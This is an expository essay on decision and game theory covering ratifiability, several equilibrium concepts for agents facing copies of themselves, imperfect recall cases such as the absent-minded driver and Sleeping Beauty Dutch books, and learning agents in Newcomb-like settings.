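Consistent predictions don't settle how an agent should treat a copy of itself. The agents in that construction regard their own strategy as separate from the world they predict, so they would defect in a single round against a copy. Meulemans and colleagues also use reflective oracles, but their agents can take their own cooperation as evidence that a copy will cooperate. Both kinds of agent can predict each other correctly, because an oracle gives the probability that a program will do something. Those probabilities don't specify what the copy would do if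 the agent took an action that the agent is certain not to take.

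## How is ratifiability related to equilibrium in games?

A set of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player could raise her expected payoff by switching to another strategy while the others kept theirs. Two agents are therefore in a Nash equilibrium when they predict each other correctly and each does the best it can given its prediction. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting gives each player a higher payoff whatever the other does.

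Other games have several. In the hawk-dove game, two players dispute a resource, and each can either fight for it (hawk) or be ready to share it (dove). With payoffs that the game theorist Robert Aumann preferred, a player gets:

| | The other plays dove | The other plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | 6 | 2 |
| Hawk | 7 | 0 |

In two of the Nash equilibria, one player plays hawk and the other plays dove. In a third, each player independently plays dove with probability 2/3. The expected payoff of dove is then 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 14/3, or about 4.67, and that of hawk is the same, 7 × 2/3 = 14/3, so neither player gains by changing.

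### Ratifiable policies against a copy

Suppose an agent is choosing a policy π, which may be random, and knows that its opponent will have the same policy but make its own random draws. The state is then the opponent's policy. Let u(ρ, π) be the expected payoff of using policy ρ against an opponent who uses π. If the agent supposes that it will use π, it expects the opponent to use π as well, so U(ρ | π) is simply u(ρ, π). By Skyrms's definition, π is ratifiable if

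u(π, π) ≥ u(ρ, π) for every policy ρ.

In a symmetric game, where the players have the same options and payoffs, a policy π is ratifiable against a copy exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to use π. The condition for ratifiability is the same as the first player's equilibrium condition, and the second player's condition is identical because the game is symmetric.

Nash proved that every finite symmetric game has an equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy, so an agent that can randomize always has a ratifiable policy against a copy. The agent cannot reach the equilibria in which the players use different strategies. In the hawk-dove game, only the policy of playing dove with probability 2/3 is ratifiable.

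EDT ranks policies by u(π, π), the payoff when both players use π. If both play dove with probability p, each expects 9p − 3p², which is highest when p is 1. An agent that follows EDT therefore always plays dove and gets 6, compared with about 4.67 from the ratifiable policy. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the corresponding payoffs are 3 and 1. But the two standards need not conflict. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) proves a result which implies that the best policy for two copies is also a Nash equilibrium if the players always receive the same payoff as each other. For the copies that lose 50 if both do act 1 and 100 if both do act 2, for example, doing act 1 with probability 2/3 is both the best policy for the pair and the only ratifiable one.

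The demon examples above correspond to familiar kinds of games. Skyrms points out that an agent facing the Nice Demon is in effect playing a coordination game, in which both players want their choices to match. Such games have several equilibria, which is why both acts are ratifiable. The Mean Demon's game is one of pure conflict, and such games often have no equilibrium unless the players can randomize.

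### From common knowledge to correlated equilibrium

In 1974 Aumann introduced a wider notion of equilibrium that lets the players' acts depend on each other. A device picks a pair of acts at random, using probabilities that both players know, and shows each player only her own act. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if neither player would gain by choosing a different act while the other follows the device.

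In the hawk-dove game, the device might choose with equal probability between "both dove", "first dove, second hawk" and "first hawk, second dove". A player who hears "dove" knows that the other player is equally likely to be a dove or a hawk. Obeying is worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and switching to hawk is worth (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5, so she obeys. A player who hears "hawk" knows that the other is a dove, so she also obeys, because hawk gets her 7 and dove would get her 6. Each player expects 5 on average, which is more than the 4.67 they would expect if they randomized independently. The best correlated equilibrium that treats the players alike is worth 5.25 to each.

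Each of these comparisons is a ratifiability test. The 4 is U(dove | dove) and the 3.5 is U(hawk | dove), because hearing "dove" changes the player's beliefs in the same way as supposing she will play dove.

In 1987 Aumann argued that rational players will be in a correlated equilibrium even without a device if their rationality is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. According to Skyrms, ratifiability is key to this argument, although Aumann did not isolate the idea and was not in touch with the philosophers debating it.

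Each player treats the others' acts as the state and, after receiving some private information, will choose an act with the highest U. Since she knows in advance that she will choose this way, the ratifiability lemma applies, and she is certain that she will choose a ratifiable act. If somebody told her privately which act it would be, she would have no reason to choose another. The players' private information therefore plays the same role as the device's messages.

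The kind of equilibrium that follows depends on what else the players have in common. If they start with different probabilities, the equilibrium is only "subjective", meaning each player sees no reason to deviate given her own beliefs. If they start with the same probabilities, they are in a correlated equilibrium of the kind the device produces. If they also know from the start what they will all do, they are in a Nash equilibrium.

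None of this makes cooperation rational in the prisoner's dilemma. A device could tell both players to cooperate, and each would be sure that the other had received the same instruction, but each would still do better by defecting. The correlation gives a player information about what the other will do, but that expectation doesn't change when she considers disobeying. Like the lemma, Aumann's argument applies only to players who maximise U.

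### Dependency equilibria

In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn (2007) proposes a kind of equilibrium for players who reason evidentially. He had thought of it 24 years earlier but put it aside because it seemed to him "of doubtful sense". He returned to it because he found it unacceptable that ideally rational players should have to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, even in every round when they repeat the game a known number of times.

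Let p(b | a) be the probability that the other player does b given that one does a oneself. A correlated equilibrium requires, for every act a that a player might take and every alternative a′,

Σ p(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(b | a) × u(a′, b)

where the sum runs over the other player's acts. A dependency equilibrium requires

Σ p(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(b | a′) × u(a′, b).

The only change is on the right, where the player's beliefs about the other player now vary with the act she is considering. The two sides of the second line are V(a) and V(a′), so in a dependency equilibrium every act with positive probability has the highest V.

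The second formula is undefined if a′ has probability zero, so Spohn treats such a case as the limit of cases in which every pair of acts has positive probability. Suppose both players almost certainly cooperate, the probability that both defect is a small ε, and each of the two mismatches has the far smaller probability ε². A player who defects is then nearly certain that the other has defected too. As ε shrinks to zero, the value of cooperating approaches 3 and the value of defecting approaches 1, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

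Mutual defection is also one, as is every other Nash equilibrium. There are intermediate cases too. If each player cooperates half the time and their choices match with probability 5/7, cooperating and defecting both have a V of 15/7. A match probability of 5/7 is also the threshold at which EDT is indifferent in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

The definition is very permissive. Spohn proves that any definite pair of acts is a dependency equilibrium if both players like it at least as much as some Nash equilibrium. Some dependency equilibria are also bad for both players. Suppose two friends want to go to a concert together but prefer different ones. If each is certain that the other will be at a different concert whichever one they choose, they are in a dependency equilibrium, because each expects nothing from either concert and so has no reason to change. The definition excludes none of these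 beliefs, so an agent can use it to check whether a choice fits the expectations it already has, but not to work out what to expect of a copy.

Spohn worried that the idea looked like "causal nonsense", because each player's act seems to depend on the other's. He answers that the players' decision situations, which include their beliefs, desires and intentions, may have a common cause that correlates their acts without a causal loop. A later paper, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus's *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems*, makes explicit the assumption that the players' choices are causally independent but not probabilistically independent, which fits two copies of a program well.

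This answers the charge of a causal loop, but a causal theorist can accept the common cause and still defect. Spohn adds that the players are free either to break the link between them and defect, or to maintain it and cooperate. That freedom is hard to reconcile with his defence of cooperation, because a player who could break the link alone would get 5 by doing so. An exact copy could not break it alone.

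Spohn had argued in 1977 that probabilities for one's own acts play no role in a decision, yet his equilibrium assigns a probability to every act. He reconciles the two by interpreting the probabilities of a player's acts as other people's beliefs about what she will do.

### Evidential and Kantian equilibria

*Evidential Equilibria* (Al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2015) starts from prisoner's dilemma experiments, in which more than half of the subjects cooperate. Those who cooperate tend to expect most others to cooperate, while those who defect expect most others to defect. To describe this, Al-Nowaihi and Dhami give each player a "social projection function", which maps each strategy she might choose to what she expects the others to do. She reasons causally if the function is constant and evidentially if it varies with her strategy.

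In an evidential equilibrium, each player chooses the best strategy according to her own projection function. The equilibrium is "consistent" if every player's expectations are correct. When everyone reasons causally, a consistent evidential equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

The simplest evidential function is the identity function, under which a player expects the others to do exactly what she does. In the prisoner's dilemma, she compares a payoff of 3 if both cooperate with 1 if both defect, so she cooperates. If both players think this way, both cooperate and their expectations are correct. If one thinks this way and the other reasons causally, the first cooperates, the second defects, and the first gets nothing. This outcome is still an evidential equilibrium, but not a consistent one.

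Al-Nowaihi and Dhami describe this way of thinking without recommending it. They regard it as a mental shortcut that people use without noticing, and cite experiments in which people kept using it while busy with another mental task and needed effort to suppress it. The correlation between people's choices and their expectations is weaker evidence that people think this way, because someone who already expects others to cooperate may cooperate out of fairness.

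In 2010 the economist John Roemer defended cooperation without appealing to evidence. In a symmetric game, his Kantian equilibrium is the strategy that each player would most like everybody to use. When players contribute different amounts, the contributions are in equilibrium if no player would want them all to rise or fall by the same proportion. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player prefers general cooperation to general defection, so cooperation is the Kantian choice. An evidential player also cooperates against a copy of herself, but only because she predicts that the copy will act as she does. The Kantian choice depends on what she would want everyone to do, so it is still cooperation when she faces a stranger who is likely to defect.

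### Partial similarity

Most pairs of agents are neither exact copies nor wholly independent. Kundu and colleagues cover the range between these extremes with a single number, in a concept they designed to describe how language models respond to being told how similar another player is. Suppose both players in a symmetric game use strategy s, and one of them considers switching to s′. She assumes that the other will make the same switch with probability b and will otherwise stay with s. The strategy s is a "b-similarity equilibrium" if no switch would then raise her expected payoff:

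u(s, s) ≥ (1 − b) × u(s′, s) + b × u(s′, s′) for every s′.

If b is 0, this is the condition for a Nash equilibrium. If b is 1, the other player always follows, so s must be the best strategy for both to use. Roemer gives the same answer.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting expects 5(1 − b) + b = 5 − 4b. This is no more than 3 if b is at least 1/2, so a cooperating player then gains nothing by switching to outright defection. A player who switches from defecting to cooperating expects 3b, which is no more than 1 if b is at most 1/3. The same thresholds appeared in van Fraassen's variant of the prisoner's dilemma, in which the players depart from their decisions by accident.

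The full definition also allows a player to switch to a random strategy, which makes cooperation harder to sustain. Suppose a player who always cooperates considers switching to defecting 1% of the time. With probability b, the other player adopts the same rule but makes separate random draws, so the two almost never defect together. She gains 2 each time she defects alone and loses 3 each time the other player does, which happens b times as often. Switching is therefore worthwhile if b is below 2/3. Full cooperation is an equilibrium only when b is at least 2/3, and full defection only when b is at most 1/4. Between these values, each player cooperates in equilibrium with probability (4b − 1)/(1 + b), which is 2/3 when b is 1/2. With the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 that Kundu and colleagues use, the equilibrium changes directly from defection to cooperation at b = 1/2.

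The similarity of 1/2 that can protect cooperation against outright defection is a different measure from the match probability of 5/7 that EDT requires. Similarity is the probability b that a partner copies one's choice, but a partner who isn't copying may still match it by chance. If such a partner tosses a fair coin, EDT favours cooperation once b exceeds 3/7, at which point the total probability of a match is 3/7 + 4/7 × 1/2 = 5/7. The threshold for b is 1/3 if a partner who isn't copying always defects, and 1/2 if such a partner always cooperates. To work out an expected value, one therefore needs to know what a "60% similar" agent does in the other 40% of cases.

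Cooperation in larger groups can require a higher b. In a public goods game, each player can contribute 1 unit, and the organiser multiplies all contributions by 1.5 and divides the total equally among the players. With three players, a contributor gets back 0.5 from her own contribution and expects 0.5b more from each of the other two, so contributing is worthwhile if b is at least 1/2. As the group grows, this threshold rises towards 2/3.

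A b-similarity equilibrium does not always exist. Kundu and colleagues prove this with a game like rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 2, a loss −2 and a tie 1. If both players always choose rock, each gets 1. Switching to paper gives an expected score of 2(1 − b) + b = 2 − b, which is more than 1 unless b is 1. If both choose at random, each averages 1/3. Switching to always choosing rock gives (1 − b)/3 + b, which is more than 1/3 unless b is 0, because a tie is certain if the partner makes the same switch. Kundu and colleagues show that every other strategy also fails. Two-player symmetric games with only two actions, including the prisoner's dilemma, always have a b-similarity equilibrium.

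Kundu and colleagues present their concept as a description of behaviour. They accept that it will not persuade a causal theorist, who would defect at every value of b.

### Embedded equilibria

In the similarity equilibrium, b is a given number. Meulemans and colleagues instead want agents to learn from experience how their choices are related. Their agents have beliefs about "universes", each of which specifies every player's policy, including the agent's own.

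In an embedded equilibrium, each player's policy must be a best response to what the others actually do and to what they would do if she acted differently. The players' actual policies determine what the others would do when she takes an act that she sometimes takes. For acts that she never takes, this is determined by a probability distribution q over possible universes, which all the players know and share. If q contains only universes in which the two players are identical, a player considering defection infers that the other would defect too, so mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. If q treats the policies as independent, defecting would give her a payoff of 5, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. Nash equilibria are the special case in which each player treats the others' policies as fixed.

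In a subjective version, each player relies on her own beliefs. These beliefs must be correct about everything that actually happens, but they can be wrong about what would have happened otherwise.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents of this kind who play a game repeatedly and see every move eventually get arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. The result requires the grain-of-truth condition, which here covers the agent's own behaviour as well as the other players'. Each agent must also assign positive probability to each of its own acts, so that its conditional probabilities are defined. If the agents also share the same beliefs, they approach an embedded equilibrium rather than only a subjective one.

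Cooperation can emerge between two identical agents who repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, even if each cares only about the current round. Suppose each starts with a probability of 0.2 that the other is an exact copy, and otherwise believes that the other's policy was drawn independently from the same pool as its own. At first both defect. Every round in which they make the same move is evidence that they are copies, and once the probability of this exceeds one half, both start to cooperate and never stop. This happens as soon as a policy from the pool has less than a 25% chance of having defected in every round so far. If at least a quarter of the pool would keep defecting forever against a defector, both agents always defect.

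The agents' initial beliefs therefore determine whether they cooperate or defect, and the theorem allows either. Experience doesn't correct those beliefs, because the agents always make the same move and so never find out what would happen if only one of them changed. In settings more complex than simple repeated games, agents must also learn what rewards their actions bring, and subjective embedded equilibrium excludes almost nothing. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of non-random policies can then be such an equilibrium, since an agent might believe that any departure from its policy would be disastrous and never test the belief. A later paper, *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), uses the embedded equilibrium to explain why agents built on foundation models cooperate.

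### Cooperation through submitted policies

Similar agents can also cooperate without evidential reasoning if their acts can depend on a comparison between them. Kundu and colleagues contrast their concept with a game that Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues studied in 2023, in which two players each submit a policy, for example as a program. A mechanism computes a number for how different the two policies are, and each policy then chooses an act based on that number.

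In a simplified version, the mechanism reports only "same" or "different", and both players submit the policy "cooperate if the report is 'same', otherwise defect". Each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the report changes to "different", the other player's policy defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for both players to submit the original policy. If the report is wrong with probability e, staying with the policy is worth 3(1 − e) + e = 3 − 2e, and switching to a policy that always defects is worth 5e + (1 − e) = 1 + 4e. The equilibrium still holds as long as e is no more than 1/3.

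An agent that follows CDT can cooperate here, because the policy it submits affects the report and therefore what the other player does. The state is now the policy that the other player submitted, which the agent holds fixed as usual. Submitting the cooperative policy is also ratifiable, because if the other player had submitted it too, the agent would do worse with any other policy. Submitting a policy that always defects is ratifiable as well, so the players still have to settle on the better equilibrium.

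The arrangement works only if something compares the policies before the players act and if the players can't change them afterwards. The ordinary twin prisoner's dilemma includes no such comparison, so CDT still recommends defection.

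## What if the other deciders are the same agent at other times?

The other decider that chooses exactly as an agent does can be the same agent at another time, rather than a copy. The agent may face the same situation twice and be unable to tell which time it is. It then uses the same policy both times, because nothing it can observe would lead it to act differently. This is a case of imperfect recall, in which an agent loses information it once had. Here, it forgets that it has already made the choice.

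Such cases are more plausible for programs than for people. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives several examples. A program may have to delete private data after using it, or run on many machines that can't communicate. It may also face a choice in a simulation meant to test whether it can be trusted, and later face the same choice in the real world without remembering the simulation.

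### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) gives the standard example. A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

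If he can't randomize, he should plan to continue, since he gets 1 by always continuing and 0 by always exiting. But once he reaches an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting seems worth 2. He wants to change his plan although he has learned nothing new, since he always knew he would reach an exit.

He can do better by randomizing. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is

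4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. This is the ex ante optimal policy, the one with the highest expected value as judged before the problem begins. Randomizing helps because he can get home only by acting differently at two exits that he can't tell apart.

Whether he will want to keep to this policy on the road depends partly on where he thinks he is. Suppose he gives every moment of choice equal weight. In three drives under the best policy, he reaches the first exit three times and the second, on average, twice. So when he reaches an exit, he thinks the probability that it is the first is 3/5.

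A driver who follows CDT assumes that his present choice has no effect on what he does at the other exit, where he will continue with probability 2/3. If he is at the first exit and continues, he can expect 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. So

U(exit) = 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

U(continue) = 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

Exiting, continuing and any mixture of the two are equally good, so the best policy is ratifiable. It is also the only ratifiable policy, because exiting would be better if he expected to continue more than two times in three, and continuing would be better if he expected to do so less often. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that, with these beliefs, every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable in any problem where one agent faces the same situation repeatedly.

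They did not think this settled the matter. The test assumes that the driver can depart from his policy at one exit without departing from it at the other. They found both this assumption and the opposite one, that he will do at the other exit whatever he does now, somewhat appealing, but thought neither right in every case. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) replied that the driver's considerations when planning and on the road do differ, but that there is no paradox.

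### Counting the same effect twice

A driver who follows EDT takes the opposite view. Whatever probability p he adopts now is evidence that he uses the same p at the other exit. If he is also 3/5 sure that he is at the first exit, he calculates

V(p) = 3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 at p = 2/3. He therefore abandons the best policy, p = 2/3, even though drivers who continue with probability 1/3 at every exit average only 1. Once he adopts p = 1/3, he becomes 3/4 sure that he is at the first exit, and p = 1/2 then looks best. If he keeps revising, he settles on p = 4/9, which averages about 1.19, compared with 1.33 for the best policy.

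The driver mistakenly counts the same effect twice. A drive that passes the first exit contains two moments of choice, so weighting moments equally already gives such drives double weight. Under EDT, he then credits each of those moments with the effects of both choices. Under CDT, he would credit each moment only with its own effect, so the double weight would cause no error.

The evidential driver chooses the best policy again if he instead gives each complete drive the probability it had in the bar. Every drive reaches at least one exit, so on this view he learns nothing by reaching one. For a policy p, he gives probability 1 − p to ending in the disastrous area, p(1 − p) to ending at home and p² to ending at the motel. V(p) is then 4p − 3p², as it was in the bar, and he chooses 2/3.

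He has to recalculate these probabilities for each policy he considers. Suppose he instead takes the probabilities for p = 2/3 and splits the probability of each drive that reaches the second exit evenly between the two exits. He is then 2/3 sure that he is at the first exit, and if he holds that figure fixed, under EDT he should continue with probability 5/12. The same figure would mislead a causal driver into valuing exiting at 4/3 and continuing at 5/3, so the best policy would no longer be ratifiable.

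Tewolde and colleagues set out how ex ante optimality relates to evidential and causal reasoning. If a situation may not arise, an evidential agent who faces it divides the probability of each complete course of events by the probability that the situation arises. The agent's choices in that situation can't change the divisor, so if its policy for other situations stays fixed, it ranks policies for this one just as it would have beforehand. An ex ante optimal policy therefore still ranks highest for the evidential agent in any situation that arises. Every policy that meets this evidential standard is also ratifiable for a causal agent that weights moments equally.

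The converse does not hold. In a simplified version of one of their examples, an agent chooses left, centre or right twice, each time without knowing whether it has chosen before, and gets 5 only if it goes left the first time and right the second. Always choosing centre earns nothing, but it is ratifiable, because the agent can't get the 5 by changing only one of its choices. An evidential agent considers changing its policy at both moments, so it prefers to toss a coin between left and right each time, which earns 5/4 on average.

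### Bets on Sleeping Beauty

Philosophers know these two ways of forming beliefs from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, again on Tuesday with no memory of Monday. "Thirders" weight every waking equally, so they give heads a probability of 1/3 when she wakes. "Halfers" keep the probability at 1/2, because she was certain to wake at least once.

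Beauty can be sure to lose money if her beliefs and her decision theory don't fit together. In a case from Rachael Briggs, Beauty can make a bet on Sunday that wins 15 if the coin lands heads and loses 15 on tails. At each waking, she can make another that loses 20 on heads and wins 5 on tails. The bookmaker adds a few cents to each bet. For a thirder who follows EDT, accepting the waking bet means accepting it on both days if the coin landed tails. Without the added cents, its value is therefore 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × 10 = 0, so with them she takes it. Together, the Sunday and waking bets lose her about 5 however the coin lands. Christopher Hitchcock had earlier devised a similar Dutch book against halfers who follow CDT.

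Briggs also proved that no Dutch book of this kind works against thirders who follow CDT or halfers who follow EDT. So a halfer can blame her losses on her decision theory instead of her beliefs. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halving this way, arguing that CDT does not suit the problem.

### Conitzer's Dutch book

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) drops that assumption and presents bets that guarantee a loss for both halfers and thirders if they follow EDT.

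In his variant, Beauty always wakes on both days, again without remembering Monday on Tuesday. One coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Before the experiment, she can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if the second coin lands "grey". Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if it landed "opposite". Her net gains from accepting everything are:

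| Monday, Tuesday | White, grey | White, black | Black, white | Black, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet before the experiment | 22 | −20 | −20 | 22 |
| Bet on Monday | −24 | 9 | 9 | −24 |
| Bet on Tuesday | none | 9 | 9 | none |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The bet before the experiment has an expected gain of 1, so she takes it under either theory. Suppose she then wakes in a white room. Three of the four sequences contain a white room. Each of these three contains exactly one, and they are equally likely. Halfers and thirders therefore agree that the second coin landed "opposite" with probability 2/3. Under CDT, the new bet is worth 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2, so she declines it.

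Under EDT, accepting in a white room is evidence that she also accepts in a black one, since the two colours play the same part in the problem. She therefore expects to gain 9 twice if the coin landed "opposite". The bet is worth 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she accepts it, and she accepts in a black room by the same reasoning. She then loses 2 for certain.

Before the experiment, she could have seen that always accepting the later bet loses 3 on average. She misjudges it in the white room because she considers only some of the cases in which she would accept in a black room. Seeing white rules out the sequence "black, grey", the only sequence in which accepting in a black room costs her money.

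The argument assumes that a choice can be evidence about choices made with different but symmetric information. An evidentialist could deny this and treat a choice in a white room as no evidence about a choice in a black one. Conitzer finds that unreasonable, and adds that one could stipulate that a brain scan has shown that the colour of the room doesn't affect Beauty's decisions. Her choices in the two rooms need not be perfectly correlated. If accepting in one room, compared with declining, raises the probability that she accepts in the other by d, then accepting the bet is worth 6d − 2 more than declining it, so she accepts whenever d exceeds 1/3.

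The problem also arises without memory loss. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two psychological twins, one of whom wakes whenever Beauty would have woken in a white room and the other whenever she would have woken in a black one. They can't communicate, and they bet from a joint account that both want to maximize. Each takes her own choice as evidence of the other's, and together they lose 2. Conitzer is more cautious about calling this irrational, because rational agents can do badly as a group in the prisoner's dilemma. But unlike the prisoners, the twins want exactly the same thing, so the case is awkward for anyone who adopts EDT in order to cooperate with copies.

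### Replies to the Dutch book

One reply, from *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, is that if Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, EDT recommends that she commit to not taking every bet. If she can't, then on waking she should judge the bet by what she now believes, even though the whole set of bets looked bad on Sunday. This reply is consistent, but it weakens an evidentialist's case against CDT, because on Sunday Beauty would pay up to 3 to stop the later offers, much as the causal buyer of boxes paid to cancel a sale he could have refused.

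Another reply is to choose a whole policy by its value before the experiment. Accepting in both rooms has a value of −3, so she declines. This approach abandons the usual form of EDT, in which an agent uses everything it has learned by the time it acts.

She could also keep the usual form but treat white and black rooms as one situation. Every sequence contains at least one such room, so a halfer who ignored the colour would keep the probability of "opposite" at 1/2. The bet would then be worth 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3, and she would decline it. Conitzer considered a similar grouping of the rooms and objected that it seems hard to justify except by the bets on offer, which shouldn't affect what she believes about a coin.

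Even without differences in information, halving suits EDT only under certain conditions. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes ten people in separate cubicles. If a coin lands heads, one of them, picked at random, gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, all ten do. Suppose everyone with a jacket may take a bet that wins $6 on heads and loses $1 on tails, and each person cares only about their own money. Someone who keeps the probability of heads at 1/2 values the bet at $2.50 and takes it. Judged before the coin toss, the policy of taking it loses 20 cents on average, because each person has a 5% chance of the coin landing heads and getting a jacket, and a 50% chance of it landing tails and getting one. Weighting every jacket equally gives heads a probability of 1/11, so someone who does this rightly declines.

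The beliefs that lead an evidential agent to the best policy depend on how closely others' choices match its own and on whether it cares about their payoffs. The essay calls it bizarre to adjust beliefs about a coin to fit these facts, and concludes that we should judge beliefs about location on their own merits. If that is right, EDT's success with halving is no reason to accept halving, but an evidential agent with other beliefs still needs some way to avoid the losses.

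### Can CDT justify the best policy?

Changing an agent's beliefs about its location can also change what CDT recommends in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent can't be sure that it isn't the simulation. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that it is. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real agent's box. If it is the real agent, taking one box loses $1,000. One-boxing is then better by 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500. This calculation doesn't rely on evidence about the other decision. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines how far this idea can go.

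It works well against an exact copy. Suppose an agent in the twin prisoner's dilemma wants the first player to do well but thinks it equally likely to be either player. Let p be the probability with which it expects the other player to cooperate. If it is the first player, cooperating costs that player 1 + p. If it is the second player, cooperating raises the first player's payoff by 3 if the first player cooperates and by 4 if the first player defects, or by 4 − p on average. The overall advantage of cooperating is

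1/2 × (4 − p) − 1/2 × (1 + p) = 3/2 − p

which is positive for every p from 0 to 1. CDT therefore recommends cooperating, and cooperation is the only ratifiable policy. Defection was the only ratifiable option earlier because the agent was sure which player it was.

This argument relies on two strong assumptions about the agent. The agent must care about the first player's payoff even if it is the second player, and a selfish agent might not. It must also remain unsure which player it is, even when it has evidence about this. Cooper and colleagues mention twins with shoes of different colours. If each twin uses the colour to work out which one she is, CDT again recommends defecting, so Cooper and colleagues allow an agent to assign some probability to being someone who sees something different.

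Many predictors and similar agents don't run simulations, so Cooper and colleagues describe each part of the world that depends on the agent by a function from the agent's policy to that part's policy. They proved that if these functions are differentiable (roughly, smooth), there are always beliefs that make every ex ante optimal policy ratifiable. The agent assigns some probability to being each of the parts that depend on it, with the probabilities chosen so that the causal effects of its act add up to the effect of a small change in its whole policy. If the functions are continuous but not differentiable, the agent can still approach the best policy using simulation models that fit them more and more closely.

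But a policy can be ratifiable without CDT recommending it. CDT recommends a policy, in the strong sense that applies to the exact copy, if the policy is better than the alternatives whatever the agent expects itself to do. A ratifiable policy need only be at least as good as the alternatives once the agent expects to follow it. The absent-minded driver's best policy, continuing with probability 2/3, meets this weaker condition. If he expects to follow it, exiting and continuing are both worth 8/5, so CDT gives him no reason to prefer the policy to always continuing or never continuing.

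A bad policy can pass the test too. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who must cooperate on two separate wakings to count as cooperating. Theodora is less decisive than Dorothea. Her chance of cooperating on each waking rises smoothly from 1/6 to 5/6 as Dorothea's rises from 0 to 1, as if she simulated Dorothea three times and usually followed the majority. Three policies are ratifiable for Dorothea:

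| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last is the best policy available to Dorothea, and the middle one is the worst. Both pass because small changes in policy make almost no difference to how well she does at a maximum or a minimum. The theorem shows that CDT can endorse the best policy once she expects to follow it, but she needs some other reason to choose it from the three.

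The two notions coincide in simpler problems. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) considers games in which coin tosses alone determine when Beauty wakes, and each waking adds its own amount to her total. The value of an act then doesn't depend on what she does at other wakings, and a thirder who follows CDT chooses the policy that is best beforehand. The driver's problem is different, because the value of continuing past the first exit depends on what he does at the second.

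Cooper and colleagues also proved that no reasonable beliefs about location will always work if the dependence can change discontinuously. Suppose a predictor pays $10 only if an agent's policy is to press each of two buttons with probability exactly one half, and the left button also pays $1. The best policy is to randomize evenly. For that policy to be ratifiable, both buttons must have the same causal value, so the agent's beliefs about being the predictor must favour the right button by just enough to cancel the extra dollar. If the dollar were on the right button instead, the same beliefs would give that button a higher causal value, and randomizing evenly would not be ratifiable. To make it ratifiable, the agent would have to change its beliefs about where it is just because the dollar had moved, which Cooper and colleagues do not allow.

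## What do learning agents settle on when the world responds to their policy?

A reinforcement learning (RL) agent can act without a decision theory. It tries actions, receives numerical rewards and comes to prefer the actions that have brought high rewards. Designers usually assume that the reward depends only on the agent's situation and action. This assumption fails when others know how the agent tends to behave. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers can't tell which style it has picked, so careful driving may well bring the higher reward in this trial. But once people know that a whole fleet always drives carefully, they start cutting the cars off, and careful driving brings less reward than it did in the trial.

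Bell and colleagues call such a setting a Newcomb-like decision process. The agent draws each action from its policy, and its reward and next situation can depend on the policy as well as on the action. In their main examples, the agent faces the same situation over and over. It keeps an estimate Q of the reward for each action, and after trying an action it sets

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × reward

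where α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. It then needs a rule for turning estimates into choices. An "ε-greedy" agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except in a small fraction ε of rounds, when it tries something else. A "softmax" agent gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/β), so better-looking actions are more likely, and a lower "temperature" β makes the preference sharper. Both ε and β normally shrink towards zero as the agent learns.

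### Newcomb's problem by trial and error

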